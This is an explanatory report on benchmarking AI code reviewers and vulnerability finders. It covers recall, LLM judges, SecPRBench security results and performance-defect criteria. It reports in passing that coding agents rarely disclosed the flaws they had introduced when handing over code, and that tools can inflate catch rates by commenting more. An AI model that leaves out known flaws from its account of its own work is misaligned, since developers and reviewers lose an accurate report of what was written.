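The researchers kept 174 of the 500 issues in the human-screened part of SWE-bench, 63 of them from the web framework Django. Each pull request has one known defect. Four models reviewed the diffs, either in one pass or with a self-reflection step, in which the model criticised and revised its own review. The researchers also tested Gemini Code Assist, whose model Google doesn't disclose. With self-reflection, GPT-5-mini found 33.7% of the known defects and GPT-5.2 found 33.0%, the two best results. Without it, they found roughly 23% and 29%.

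Neither model was new when the benchmark came out. GPT-5.2 was about a year old and several releases behind GPT-6.2 Astra, so the "about a third" figure applies to models from late 2025. The two GPT models also found a larger share of the more severe defects. GPT-5.2, for example, found 45.8% of the high-severity defects and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones.

Gemini Code Assist's 8.1% recall needs the same care. The judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful, so most of what it told developers was true and helpful, but it rarely mentioned the one defect on the list. Some of those comments may have described other real defects, which count towards usefulness but not recall. A team that looked only at recall would have thought the reviewer nearly worthless, even though it looks very good on usefulness alone.

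Traced bugs are hard to dismiss as matters of taste, because someone ran into each one and someone else fixed it. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) uses stronger evidence of harm, drawing on crash records and fault reports from failures that cost a company significant sums.

The same selection makes the test hard, because every one of these bugs got through whatever review the project gave it at the time. The original reviewers would score close to zero on CR-Bench-v2, whereas human reviewers score 100% on c-CRAB by construction. Finding a third of these bugs is therefore a better result for a model than it looks. The list also leaves out defects that nobody has reported yet and those that a reviewer caught before merging. Maintainability defects rarely appear, because users don't file bug reports about coupling. `git blame` identifies the last person to change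 a line, but that person may only have moved it.

Greptile's test similarly traces 50 historical bug fixes in five repositories back to the changes that introduced the bugs. Qodo says that a tool scores a catch in this test if it comments on the right line about the target bug, and that other comments don't affect the score, no matter how many are wrong. A tool can therefore raise its catch rate by commenting more.

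### Findings pooled from several reviewers

If every reviewer misses different things, combining several of them should produce a longer list. AACR-Bench, on which Li, Zhuang and colleagues compared their tool with Claude Code and Codex, has a ground truth built this way. According to its documentation (*AACR-Bench*), the builders took the human comments on 200 pull requests from 50 projects, used language models to add further findings, and had experts check the result over several rounds. The list grew to 1,505 comments. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 found the largest share of them, 28.9%.

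A pooled list still includes only the defects its contributors found, and it favours reviewers who resemble them. If a model helped to compile the list, the list will include the kinds of defects that model usually finds. If a newer model finds a different kind, its finding will look like a false alarm unless someone updates the list.

Researchers can try to estimate how many defects the whole pool missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and solve it by catching fish twice and seeing how many turn up both times. If one reviewer finds n₁ defects, another finds n₂, and m are the same, then the total is roughly

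N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

A small overlap suggests that many defects remain. The method assumes that the two reviewers miss defects independently, but language models do not. Song's trial can test the method because Song planted 150 errors. Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so the formula estimates a total of 56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102. The estimate is too low because some errors were hard for both models. Shared misses like these inflate each model's estimated recall, which for GPT-5.4 would be 63% instead of the actual 43%.

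### What developers acted on

A benchmark can judge review comments by whether developers changed their code. CodeReviewBench, by the company Martian, does this with public pull requests as they come in. It measures recall as the share of the issues developers fixed that a tool caught, and CodeRabbit had the highest recall in spring 2026, at 49.9%. According to the project's documentation, *code review benchmark*, the main reason for updating continuously is that fresh pull requests can't have been in a model's training data. The project also maintains a fixed set of 50 pull requests from five well-known programs, with a list of real issues that people verified and graded by severity.

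Counting a comment as correct if the code's author acts on it means nobody has to define a defect in advance, and the sample covers whatever developers are working on. But, as with OpenAI's figures, acting on a comment is only indirect evidence that it was right. If an author model acted on every comment, its reviewer would score perfect precision even if some of the comments were wrong.

The omissions are worse, because a developer can only fix an issue that someone has noticed. In the order export, if the review tools and the developer all overlook the missing ownership check, the recall denominator doesn't include it. A tool that reported the slow loop would then score 100% on a change that leaks customers' data. Recall measured this way tends to be higher than on a list of traced bugs, which contains only bugs that people overlooked.

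### How many defects are on the list

The benchmarks also differ in how many known defects they have per change.

| Benchmark | Pull requests | Known defects | Defects per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR-Bench-v2 | 174 | 174 | 1.0 |
| Greptile's test | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| c-CRAB | 184 | 234 | 1.3 |
| Qodo's test | 100 | 580 | 5.8 |
| AACR-Bench | 200 | 1,505 | 7.5 |

When a benchmark lists many known defects, a reviewer that posts few comments cannot reach high recall. Codex with GPT-5.5 posted 266 comments on AACR-Bench, which lists 1,505 defects. Its recall was 4.9%, and it would have been only 17.7% even if every comment had matched a different defect. OpenAI chose not to have Codex report minor issues, which lowers its recall on a benchmark that counts them. On a benchmark with one defect per pull request, a reviewer could reach full recall with one correct comment on each.

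Strict matching understates precision when a reviewer makes correct comments that aren't on the list of defects. If the list has one defect and the reviewer posts five correct comments, one of which matches it, the reviewer's precision is 20%. Pereira and colleagues avoid this by reporting usefulness instead, which requires judging every comment that isn't on the list.

### Why Copilot scores both 26% and 61%

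Two figures for one product can differ widely even when both are reported honestly, as GitHub's own benchmark, ReviewBench, shows. Zhou and Carderera de Diego say its ground truth comes from multiple sources. When Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes, queried the public leaderboard on 11 October, Copilot's Balanced tier ranked first of 28 entries, having found 26% of the confirmed issues with 87.8% precision. Less than two months later, Pogorelec reported GitHub's estimate that Balanced catches 61% of issues with 75% precision.

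The product had changed in between. The leaderboard run dates from 1 October, and Foma doesn't name the model behind it. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*, explains that GitHub has since replaced its single strong reviewer with several independent ones. Balanced now consists of three GPT-6.1 Sol reviewers, with GPT-6 Astra checking and merging their findings. (The cheaper Lite tier uses four reviewers running GPT-5.6 Luna.) GitHub justifies the design with a simple calculation. If one reviewer finds a bug with probability p, at least one of n independent reviewers finds it with probability

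1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If reviewers missed bugs independently and each caught 60%, two would catch 84% between them and three would catch 94%. At 26% each, three would catch 59%, so the redesign could account for nearly the whole difference under that assumption. It can't in practice, because the reviewers share a model and tend to miss the same bugs. GitHub found that repeating the same reviewer adds less and less after the third run.

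The recall figures also have different denominators. The leaderboard measures recall against a fixed list of issues in 219 open-source changes. The 61% comes from live pull requests, which have no such list, so GitHub had to estimate how many issues they contained. If GitHub based its estimate on what other reviewers had found, that would tend to make the estimate too low, for the reason seen in Song's data, and the recall too high. The live pull requests may also have been easier.

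Even on ReviewBench, recall depends on which issues are counted. In GitHub's $3 experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, which doesn't contradict a recall of 26% for all confirmed issues.

A buyer could sensibly use the 26% to compare Copilot with the other entries on the leaderboard, and the 61% to compare Copilot's tiers with one another. Neither figure is the chance that Copilot will catch the next bug in the buyer's code. GitHub runs both the benchmark and the top-ranked product, so it matters how much of the answer list came from Copilot's own reviews. If a large share did, Copilot would have the advantage that any contributor to a pooled list has.

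### Vendors' tests of each other

DeepSource reports that a competitor, Augment Code, ran its own evaluation on the same five repositories and that Greptile scored 45%, compared with the 82% above. Both scores measure the product with whatever model it was running at the time.

Chance is unlikely to explain why Greptile caught 82% of the bugs in its own test but 45% in Augment's. With 50 bugs, the 95% confidence interval around 82% is about 69% to 90%, and 45% is well outside it. A more likely explanation is that the second test counted more bugs. According to Qodo, Augment started with Greptile's set and added issues it found by reading the changes. Greptile's 82% corresponds to 41 of 50 bugs. If Augment's additions had brought the total to 91 and Greptile had caught only the same 41, its recall would have fallen to 45% even though its reviews were no worse. These numbers are only an illustration,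 and the tests may also have differed in the product version or in how strictly they matched comments to bugs.

Augment's longer list is probably closer to what the changes contain. But Augment compiled it for a comparison that included its own tool, and a company knows what its product tends to find. Each company could have come out well without cheating, because choosing the repositories, deciding which issues count and tuning a product on similar code would be enough.

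Even the origin of the 45% is slightly unclear, because *Evaluation Rubrics and Benchmarks for AI Code Review* (2026) attributes it to a leaderboard run by another company, Propel. The same survey examined five vendors' benchmarks and found that no one had independently reproduced any of them. It also unfairly describes the difference between the vendors' 82% and SWR-Bench's 19% as a fourfold gap, since the 82% is a catch rate, which ignores false alarms, and the 19% is an F1 score, which accounts for them.

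### Judges, and experts who disagree

Every benchmark needs a way to decide whether a finding matches an item on its list. Older benchmarks compared the wording. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues show how badly this works, using a change to a Python library for Telegram bots as an example. A human reviewer warned that a function would crash on the input `[1]` because it looked inside the first element before checking that the element was a row. Codex warned of the same crash on the same input in different words. The two warnings scored 0 out of 100 on the standard measure of overlapping phrases. They scored 55 on a measure based on meaning, which doesn't show whether they match.

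Matching by location alone is not enough either. *AACR-Bench Harbor*, a packaged version of that benchmark, first compares the file, the side of the diff and the line, and then compares the meaning. Most of the recent benchmarks use an LLM judge for that final comparison.

Published checks on these judges look fairly good at first. Kumar reports a kappa of 0.75 for the judge in SWE-PRBench, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For SWR-Bench, *Evaluation Rubrics and Benchmarks for AI Code Review* reports about 90% agreement between the judge and people.

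Agreement was lower in CR-Bench-v2, where three expert developers independently labelled 60 comments written by GPT-5.2. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the majority of the experts on 71.7% of them. Pairwise agreement among the experts was about as poor, between 0.48 and 0.75. The task probably explains part of the difference from SWR-Bench. Deciding whether a comment describes a particular known bug is fairly easy, but whether some other comment is a valid suggestion or a waste of time depends on what the reader cares about.

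Pereira and colleagues also formally tested whether the judge could stand in for an expert. They removed each expert in turn and checked whether the judge matched the remaining ones about as well as the removed expert did, with an allowance in the judge's favour because experts are expensive. With an allowance of 0.3, the judge passed against two of the three experts, and with 0.5 it passed against all of them. These results are enough to justify using the judge, but the allowance is generous, and the standard is easy to meet when the experts disagree so often.

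Different judges also have different standards. Pereira and colleagues had three models score the same comments. GPT-5.4 gave each of the nine review systems its highest usefulness rating, and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave each its lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 credited eight of the nine with fewer detected defects than either of the other judges did. The three mostly agreed on which system was better. A gap between two products' scores therefore means very little unless the same judge scored both.

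Pereira and colleagues reported in the March 2026 version of *CR-Bench* that self-reflection helped GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini find more bugs but also produced more noise, and they presented this as a basic trade-off for review agents. In the November version, they found that self-reflection improved both detection and usefulness for the same two models. They had changed the evaluation, which now averaged three judges, so their earlier conclusion depended at least partly on how the agents were scored.

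Judges' mistakes also favor reviewers that post more comments. Suppose a judge wrongly matches an unrelated comment to the known defect 2% of the time. A reviewer that posts two comments on a pull request has a 4% chance of getting undeserved credit for finding the defect, while one that posts seven has a 13% chance. On a benchmark where the best systems find a third of the defects, that nine-point difference is large. c-CRAB runs tests instead of using a judge, but this requires a coding agent, which might repair a defect the review never mentioned.

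## Security defects

For security defects, researchers can settle some of these disputes by attacking the code. If an input makes a program crash or leak data after a change but not before it, the change introduced a real defect, regardless of how a judge rates the review. A reviewer rarely has such an input and must find the defect by reading the code. How hard that is depends largely on what the reviewer needs to know.

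### What a reviewer needs to know

Some security defects are visible in the changed lines. In an injection flaw, the code pastes a visitor's text into a command, and the database, shell or browser that receives the command runs part of that text as instructions. A hardcoded secret is a working password or key left in the source code. Silviu Asandei of the code-analysis company Sonar, whom Pogorelec cites, lists such secrets among the flaws AI can introduce when writing code.

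Other defects appear only when the reviewer follows data into other files. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Wasmtime, a program that runs other programs in a sandbox. After the change, Wasmtime expected table numbers in one numbering scheme, but a caller that isn't in the diff still supplied them in another, so a program could reach the wrong table.

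Missing authorisation is a different kind of defect, because every file can be consistent and the code can still let people do things they shouldn't. Authorisation decides what a user may do once a login has established who they are. Yang and colleagues give an example from Firefox, where a compromised helper process could get the more powerful main process to grant it access it shouldn't have had. To catch that, a reviewer had to know how far the main process was supposed to trust its helpers.

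| Defect | Where the evidence is | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | In the changed lines, if the visitor's text arrives there | Every added database query passes outside values as parameters |
| Hardcoded secret | In the changed lines | No added line contains a working password, key or token |
| Mismatch between files | In the callers of the changed code | Every caller supplies the kind of value that the changed function now expects |
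| Missing authorisation | In the team's rules about who may do what | Before the code reads or changes a record, it confirms that this user is allowed to |

Even the criterion for secrets takes some judgement. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) ran pattern-matching scanners over 292,527 lines from four Python projects. One scanner raised ten alerts, all false. Six were for the same kind of web address in the documentation, which used "username" and "password" as placeholders. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, raised about six times as many alerts per line. Mature public projects rarely contain live passwords, so almost any alert on them would be false. A review agent ought to recognise a placeholder, but the study didn't test any review agents.

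### The order export's missing check

The authorisation criterion works only if the reviewer knows the rule. Suppose the shop's REVIEW.md file says that customers may open only their own account and that support staff may open any. A reviewer can then work through the export:

1. The request reaches the orders of whichever account the web address names.
2. Only that account's owner and support staff may read them.
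3. `@login_required` accepts any customer, and the lines below it pass `account_id` straight to the database.

No line enforces the rule, so the code fails. Two lines before the first query would fix it:

```python
    if current_user.account_id != account_id and not current_user.is_support:
        abort(403)
```

HTTP status code 403 is the standard response for a refused request. Requiring the reviewer to quote the line that enforces the rule also helps. The original export has no such line, so the reviewer is less likely to carelessly answer "yes".

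An export endpoint that omits the check looks normal to a reviewer if no written rule requires the check and the neighbouring endpoints all omit it too. Models that write code have a similar problem. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that insecure surrounding code can lead coding agents to write vulnerable code.

The agents rarely mentioned the flaw when they handed over their code. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of its vulnerable implementations, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9% and GLM 5.3 in none. When asked to review their code, the agents often found the flaw. For security at least, a team benefits from making review a separate step, even with the same model.

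### Copilot in early 2025

Copilot's code review did very badly in an early test. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) gave the February 2025 preview pull requests containing seven sets of vulnerable code, with hundreds of documented flaws in total. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and minor style.

On WebGoat, a deliberately insecure application used for training, Copilot reviewed 1,011 files and made one comment, about a typo. On a version of the network program Wireshark with many memory flaws, it reviewed 878 files and made no comments. No developer would submit that much code in one pull request, so size may explain part of the failure. But Copilot also missed the SQL injection in a small test case, where it read four files and again flagged only spelling. It made no comments on one web service in its first review and seven in a repeat review,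 a few of them about password fields and sanitizing user input.

These results are weak evidence about current models. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic security benchmark, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But according to Yang and colleagues, CyberGym's tasks start from a known vulnerability, and the model has to build an input that triggers it. A code reviewer doesn't know whether there is a vulnerability to find, so these scores don't measure review ability.

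### Eight models on the changes that introduced real flaws

The best evidence on reviewing a single change comes from Yang and colleagues' own benchmark, SecPRBench, published in October 2026. It contains 265 vulnerabilities from nine projects written in C, C++ and Rust, including Firefox, OpenSSL (an encryption library) and V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine). The projects fixed them all between January 2025 and June 2026.

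An agent traced each fix back to the change that had introduced the flaw. For most cases, the researchers then ran one attack on three versions of the code: before the change, after the change, and after the change with the later fix added. The attack had to succeed on the second version and fail on the other two. Mechanical checks of this kind settled 217 cases, and people decided the other 48.

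Each review agent received the diff, the commit message and the repository, but had no network access or project history. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, gave credit only if a finding explained the root cause, so pointing to the right line wasn't enough. The third column of the table shows how often the correct finding came first in the report. These figures are ranges because the judge didn't always record which finding earned the credit.

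| Model | Vulnerabilities found | Correct finding came first | Cost per review | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 46–56% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 45–57% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 50–58% | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 47–55% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 41–48% | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 44–46% | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 43–46% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
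| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 20–27% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

The top four models are statistically tied, though their costs differ more than tenfold. GPT-6 Sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. The models differ mostly on the harder cases. On vulnerabilities that only a few other models found, the top four caught about half, while the other four caught at most one in five.

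Combining models helps up to a point. Three of the leading agents together found about nine in ten vulnerabilities, but all eight missed the same 23. If their misses had been independent, the expected number missed by all eight, calculated by multiplying their miss rates, would have been about 0.05. Some flaws are evidently hard for every current model, and adding another company's reviewer won't help catch them.

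The results fit the idea that defects are harder to catch when the reviewer needs to know more. The models caught about seven in ten vulnerabilities on average when the root cause lay in one file, but fewer than four in ten when it spread over five or more. The size of the change made little difference. The models caught nearly three-quarters of memory errors but only about half of logic errors, which made up most of the flaws that every model missed. Memory errors break rules that hold in any program, so they can be easier to recognize than logic errors, which may break a rule specific to the program under review.

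The benchmark covers only systems software, so none of these figures is a detection rate for missing ownership checks in web applications. Conditions also favoured the models in one respect, because every change contained a vulnerability that somebody later found and fixed. Still, 74% to 78% is far above the one-third that the best systems reached on general defects in CR-Bench-v2. Newer models and access to the repository probably explain much of that gap.

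### Right file, wrong flaw

In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a pointer into memory that curl would later free. All eight agents commented on the right file, but four reported a leak, meaning that curl never freed the memory, and the GPT models reported a logic bug. A developer who acted on the leak report could add code to free the memory and leave the dangerous pointer in place.

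A benchmark that scores only whether a reviewer correctly labels code as vulnerable would have counted many of these reports as successes. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes a review that rejects a pull request for one problem when the real flaw is in its authorisation, so fixing the reported problem would leave the flaw in place. Similarly, if the reviewer rejected the order export for a supposed injection flaw, the author model could rewrite the queries and the shop could then merge the export with the leak still in it. Yang and colleagues also cite evidence that the text accompanying a change can bias a model's judgement of whether the code is secure.

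Another way to check a detector is to pair each vulnerable piece of code with its repaired version. A detector that labels everything vulnerable catches every flaw but also flags every repair, so it gets no pair right. Earlier benchmarks such as PrimeVul and JitVul used pairs of single functions, which models had to label as vulnerable or safe. Yang and colleagues say that PrimeVul showed a sharp drop in detection under realistic conditions, and cite a 2024 study in which models sometimes gave the right label for the wrong reason. A single function may not even have a right label, because whether it is safe often depends on the code that calls it.

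In SecPRBench, the agents also reviewed a repaired version of every change. The judge never ruled that an agent had found the original flaw in the repaired code. Because the judge checked only for that flaw, this result does not show a false positive rate of zero. More than nine in ten of the reports that contained any findings still named a file where the flaw had been. Some of those findings may describe other real defects and some may be false, but nobody checked which.

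There is better evidence that the agents noticed the repairs. Seven of the eight posted fewer findings on repaired code, with drops ranging from 4% for Grok 4.6 to 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When an agent's only finding on the vulnerable version was correct, it reported nothing on the repaired version almost half the time, compared with about one time in six when that finding was a misdiagnosis.

### Review tools built for security

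OpenAI and Anthropic both offer set-ups designed for security review, which had opposite effects in SecPRBench. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin, scanning only the diff, lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall from 55.8% to 47.5% and cost about five times as much. It returned an empty report on 72 vulnerable changes, compared with 41 for the same model in the ordinary Codex tool.

Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points, at about ten times the typical cost. It caught all ten concurrency flaws, in which two simultaneous operations interfere with each other, while no ordinary reviewer caught more than six. It also caught six of the flaws that every ordinary reviewer had missed, but each was in a report with more than a dozen findings. A developer would have had to check all of those findings to benefit.

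A team that wants security reviews should therefore test a specialised tool against the plain model before paying for it. For a change to payment code, ten times $0.44 is a small amount to pay to find eight more of every hundred flaws, but it is worth paying only if someone reads the longer reports.

### What human reviewers miss

The usual baseline for human reviewers comes from a 2013 paper, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*. Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate, and reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

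The checklist experiment by Braz and colleagues showed that people also miss flaws they could recognise if they were looking for them. If a review agent's instructions always tell it to look for these flaws, nobody has to remind it for each review.

All 265 vulnerabilities in SecPRBench got into well-known projects, but that doesn't give a human detection rate, because nobody counted the flaws that reviewers stopped. None of these studies had people and current models review the same vulnerable changes. At most, the evidence shows that both people and models miss many vulnerabilities, and that a single careful human reading was never a reliable safeguard.

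### Static analysers and models together

Static analysers work best on defects that follow a fixed pattern. Amro and Alalfi explain that CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, builds a graph of the program and can trace text entered by a visitor through several functions to a database command. But it often can't determine whether a suspicious path is dangerous in practice.

A model can check the analyser's alerts before a developer sees them. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested this on the OWASP Benchmark, a public test suite for security scanners. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 with the agent program SWE-agent, removed many false alarms, but it also wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%. The kind of flaw made an enormous difference:

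| Kind of flaw | Real ones wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|
| Injection into directory or XML queries | 0% |
| Injection into web pages | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Injection into system commands | 2.4% |
| Missing security setting on a cookie | 50.0% |
| Untrusted data mixed with trusted data | 77.1% |
| Weak encryption | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

The agent handled injection almost perfectly, even though that requires following data through the code, which is supposed to be the hard part. It dismissed most of the weak hashing, which a reader can spot in a single line. These mistakes seem to have come from poor judgement, as the agent sometimes treated a real flaw as a mere departure from best practice or assumed protections that didn't exist. Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model and newer ones may do better, but the pattern suggests that a team could let the model dismiss injection alerts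 and either send cryptography alerts to a person or write a criterion that bans weak algorithms outright.

Filtering can only remove alerts, so it can't catch flaws the analyser misses, such as the order export's missing ownership check. The review agent has to read the change itself, as well as check the analyser's output, to catch that flaw.

### Searching a whole codebase

Success at finding flaws across a whole codebase doesn't necessarily mean success at reviewing a single change. A reviewer starts from a diff that usually includes the faulty file, while someone searching a codebase has to decide where to look and can't know how many flaws there are. Reports from a codebase search also go to maintainers who may not have touched the code for years, whereas a pull request's author has just written it.

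*Revelio* (June 2026) compared a purpose-built search agent with general coding agents at finding memory errors in repositories that contained 100 known vulnerabilities. Memory errors are fairly easy to prove because a crash confirms them. Revelio found 175 vulnerabilities, including some not on the known list, with no false positives. Claude Code found 55 and Codex 39, at a similar cost per vulnerability. These results suggest that how a search directs the model matters a great deal.

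*PROBE* (2026) found an even larger effect with bugs in general. Coding agents that were simply asked to audit a repository recovered under 1% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. With a purpose-built harness, the best of ten models recovered 20.8%. No configuration had a precision above 8.1% when its findings were compared with the maintainers' fixes, but a panel of LLM judges confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings as real bugs, so the agents were mostly finding bugs other than the ones maintainers had fixed.

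Different models also find different flaws. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security vendor Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three open-source projects. After removing repeats, false positives and other unusable reports from the 446 findings, Echo was left with 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, one was reported by all three models, 20 by two models and 100 by only one model.

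This looks like the opposite of the SecPRBench result, where the leading models mostly caught the same flaws. The difference probably comes from the task. In a large codebase, two models may never examine the same function, so a small overlap reflects where they looked more than which flaws they can recognise. It therefore supports using several models to search a codebase more strongly than it supports using them to review a short diff.

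### The work of checking what a search finds

*AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch them* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the security company Forescout searched for flaws in ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. Analysers first flagged suspicious code using 32 rules that the researchers had developed from earlier investigations. Claude agents then examined whether an attacker could reach and exploit that code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, with researchers stepping in where needed.

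The search produced 362 findings, or 312 after the team removed duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 of the 312, a precision of 32%. Sixty-six were previously unknown, and just over half of those had high or critical severity.

The analysis took about 10 hours. Validation took about 80, or 15 minutes per candidate and 48 minutes per confirmed vulnerability. The models cost between $1,200 and $2,300, or at most about $23 per confirmed vulnerability, so validation was probably the larger expense. Forescout compares the 90 hours with roughly nine months of manual analysis in an earlier project, but the 90 hours exclude building the system, and seven of the ten stacks had been studied before. Because the rules determined where the agents looked, the agents could have missed kinds of vulnerability that no rule covered.

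Anthropic's search is much larger. Its public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software on 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic says human triage is the bottleneck. At the rate Forescout checked its candidates, checking the rest would take one person about 8,100 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work.

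The 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, it includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The programme also gives priority to serious findings, so the unreviewed ones may be less reliable. By then Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had patched 629. Anthropic sent more than 3,200 of those reports directly to maintainers, without a check by the outside firms.

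*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much more critical of the results. It compares the 217 fixes it counts among the ledger's public entries with all 37,966 findings, which is unfair because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. It also treats about 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but Anthropic defines duplicates as bugs that Anthropic itself had recorded twice. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) likewise concludes that only part of the criticism holds, and points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix quietly in their own software.

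VulnCheck's point about curl is harder to answer. Anthropic's newer scanning service leaves more of the validation to maintainers. The curl maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities. Some of the 19 may still describe ordinary bugs, but the maintainers had to investigate each one to find out.

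Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reports the most confirmed flaws, 14,090 in 3,915 open-source projects after a two-month search with NOVA. It rates 40% of them as high or critical severity. NOVA finds, validates and reports flaws itself, so "confirmed" may be a weaker standard here than for Forescout's 99 flaws.

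## Scalability and performance defects

Slow code, unlike a memory error, is a defect only if it is too slow for the amount of data it handles, the number of people using it at once or the time they are willing to wait. A reviewer needs those numbers to judge it, and the diff rarely contains them.

| Defect | What goes wrong | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Query per item | The code sends the database a separate query for every item in a list | How long the list can get |
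| Quadratic work | The code compares every item with every other, so ten times the items means a hundred times the work | How many items there can be |
| Unbounded memory | The program loads a whole file at once, or keeps adding to a store that it never empties | The largest file, or the time between restarts |
| Missing limit or pages | A request returns every matching row instead of, say, 100 at a time | How many rows can match |
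| Lock contention | Requests queue for a lock, which lets through one at a time | How many requests arrive at once, and how long each holds the lock |
| Blocking call | A process waits for another service and can do nothing else meanwhile | How slow that service can be, and how many processes there are |

The order export has the first defect and arguably the fourth, since it always returns every order the account has ever placed.

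### Why the diff often can't settle it

The export avoids quadratic work by storing the paid orders in a set, which Python can search in a single step. If the author model had used square brackets instead of curly ones, `paid` would be a list, and Python would scan it again for every order. That would take about 20,000 comparisons for an account with 200 paid orders and about 200 million for one with 20,000. A reviewer can see the brackets in the diff but can't tell from it how large the accounts are.

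Sometimes a query isn't visible in the code that triggers it, because many programs use an object-relational mapper, a library that lets code treat database rows as ordinary objects. *Analyzing the Adoption of Database Management Systems* (2026) explains that these libraries send queries automatically, which can cause the "N+1" problem, where a program runs one query for a list and another for each of its N items. With such a library, the loop in the export might contain only `order.total`, and the reviewer would have to open another file to learn that this triggers a query.

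Defects involving locks are even harder to catch, because the code inside a lock can look fast. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, planted performance defects in seven applications built from many small services and asked coding agents to restore the lost speed. In one application, a lock let only one request at a time make five cache reads. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read that code, judged the individual reads "cheap" and left the code unchanged. Under load, requests queued for the lock and the application ran 141 times slower than it should have.

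If the five reads take 5 milliseconds in total, the lock lets through at most 200 requests a second, no matter how many processors the company adds. Nobody notices the problem at 150 requests a second, but at 250 the queue grows for as long as the traffic lasts.

### The order export at 200 and 20,000 orders

For an account with n orders, the export sends n + 2 queries. If each takes 2 milliseconds, then

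waiting time = 2 ms × (n + 2)

| Orders in the account | Queries | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the test account) | 5 | 0.01 seconds |
| 200 | 202 | 0.4 seconds |
| 2,000 | 2,002 | 4 seconds |
| 20,000 | 20,002 | 40 seconds |

If the shop wants exports to finish within a second, this code is fast enough for accounts with up to 498 orders, and a shop with no larger accounts could reasonably ignore the loop. The 2 milliseconds per query is also an assumption. If the database were in a distant data centre and each query took 50 milliseconds, even the export for the account with 200 orders would take 10 seconds.

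Traffic matters as well as the number of orders per account. Suppose the shop allows 20 open database connections and each export occupies one until it finishes. The shop can serve 50 exports a second when accounts have 200 orders each, but only one every two seconds when they have 20,000. If 20 wholesale customers with accounts that large exported at the same time, no connection would be left for anyone trying to buy something.

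### Criteria that ask for a size and a growth rate

"The code is efficient" is a poor criterion because the reviewer can answer yes without checking anything. A better one is "the export finishes within two seconds for the largest account", with the reviewer required to show the working:

- **What grows:** the number of orders in one account
- **Largest expected size:** 20,000, from the team's review instructions
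- **Growth rate:** n + 2 queries, so the time rises in proportion to the number of orders
- **Cost at that size:** 20,002 × 2 ms, or about 40 seconds
- **Answer:** no

The author can now dispute a specific number. If the largest account has 200 orders, the answer changes to yes, and nobody has to argue about whether the loop is bad style.

Some criteria don't need an estimate:

- Every new endpoint that returns a list has a maximum number of rows.
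- No added code holds a lock while waiting for a database or another service.
- Every added call to another service has a time limit.
- Code that reads uploaded files processes them in pieces of a fixed size.

The team has to supply figures such as the size of the largest account, the traffic in the busiest minute and the typical query time, and REVIEW.md is a sensible place for them. If the reviewer can't find a figure, it should ask the author instead of guessing, because a question like "how many orders can an account have?" takes a few seconds to answer. There is no good evidence yet that criteria like these help a reviewer find more slow code. The more certain benefit is that they make findings easier to check.

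### What code review benchmarks have measured

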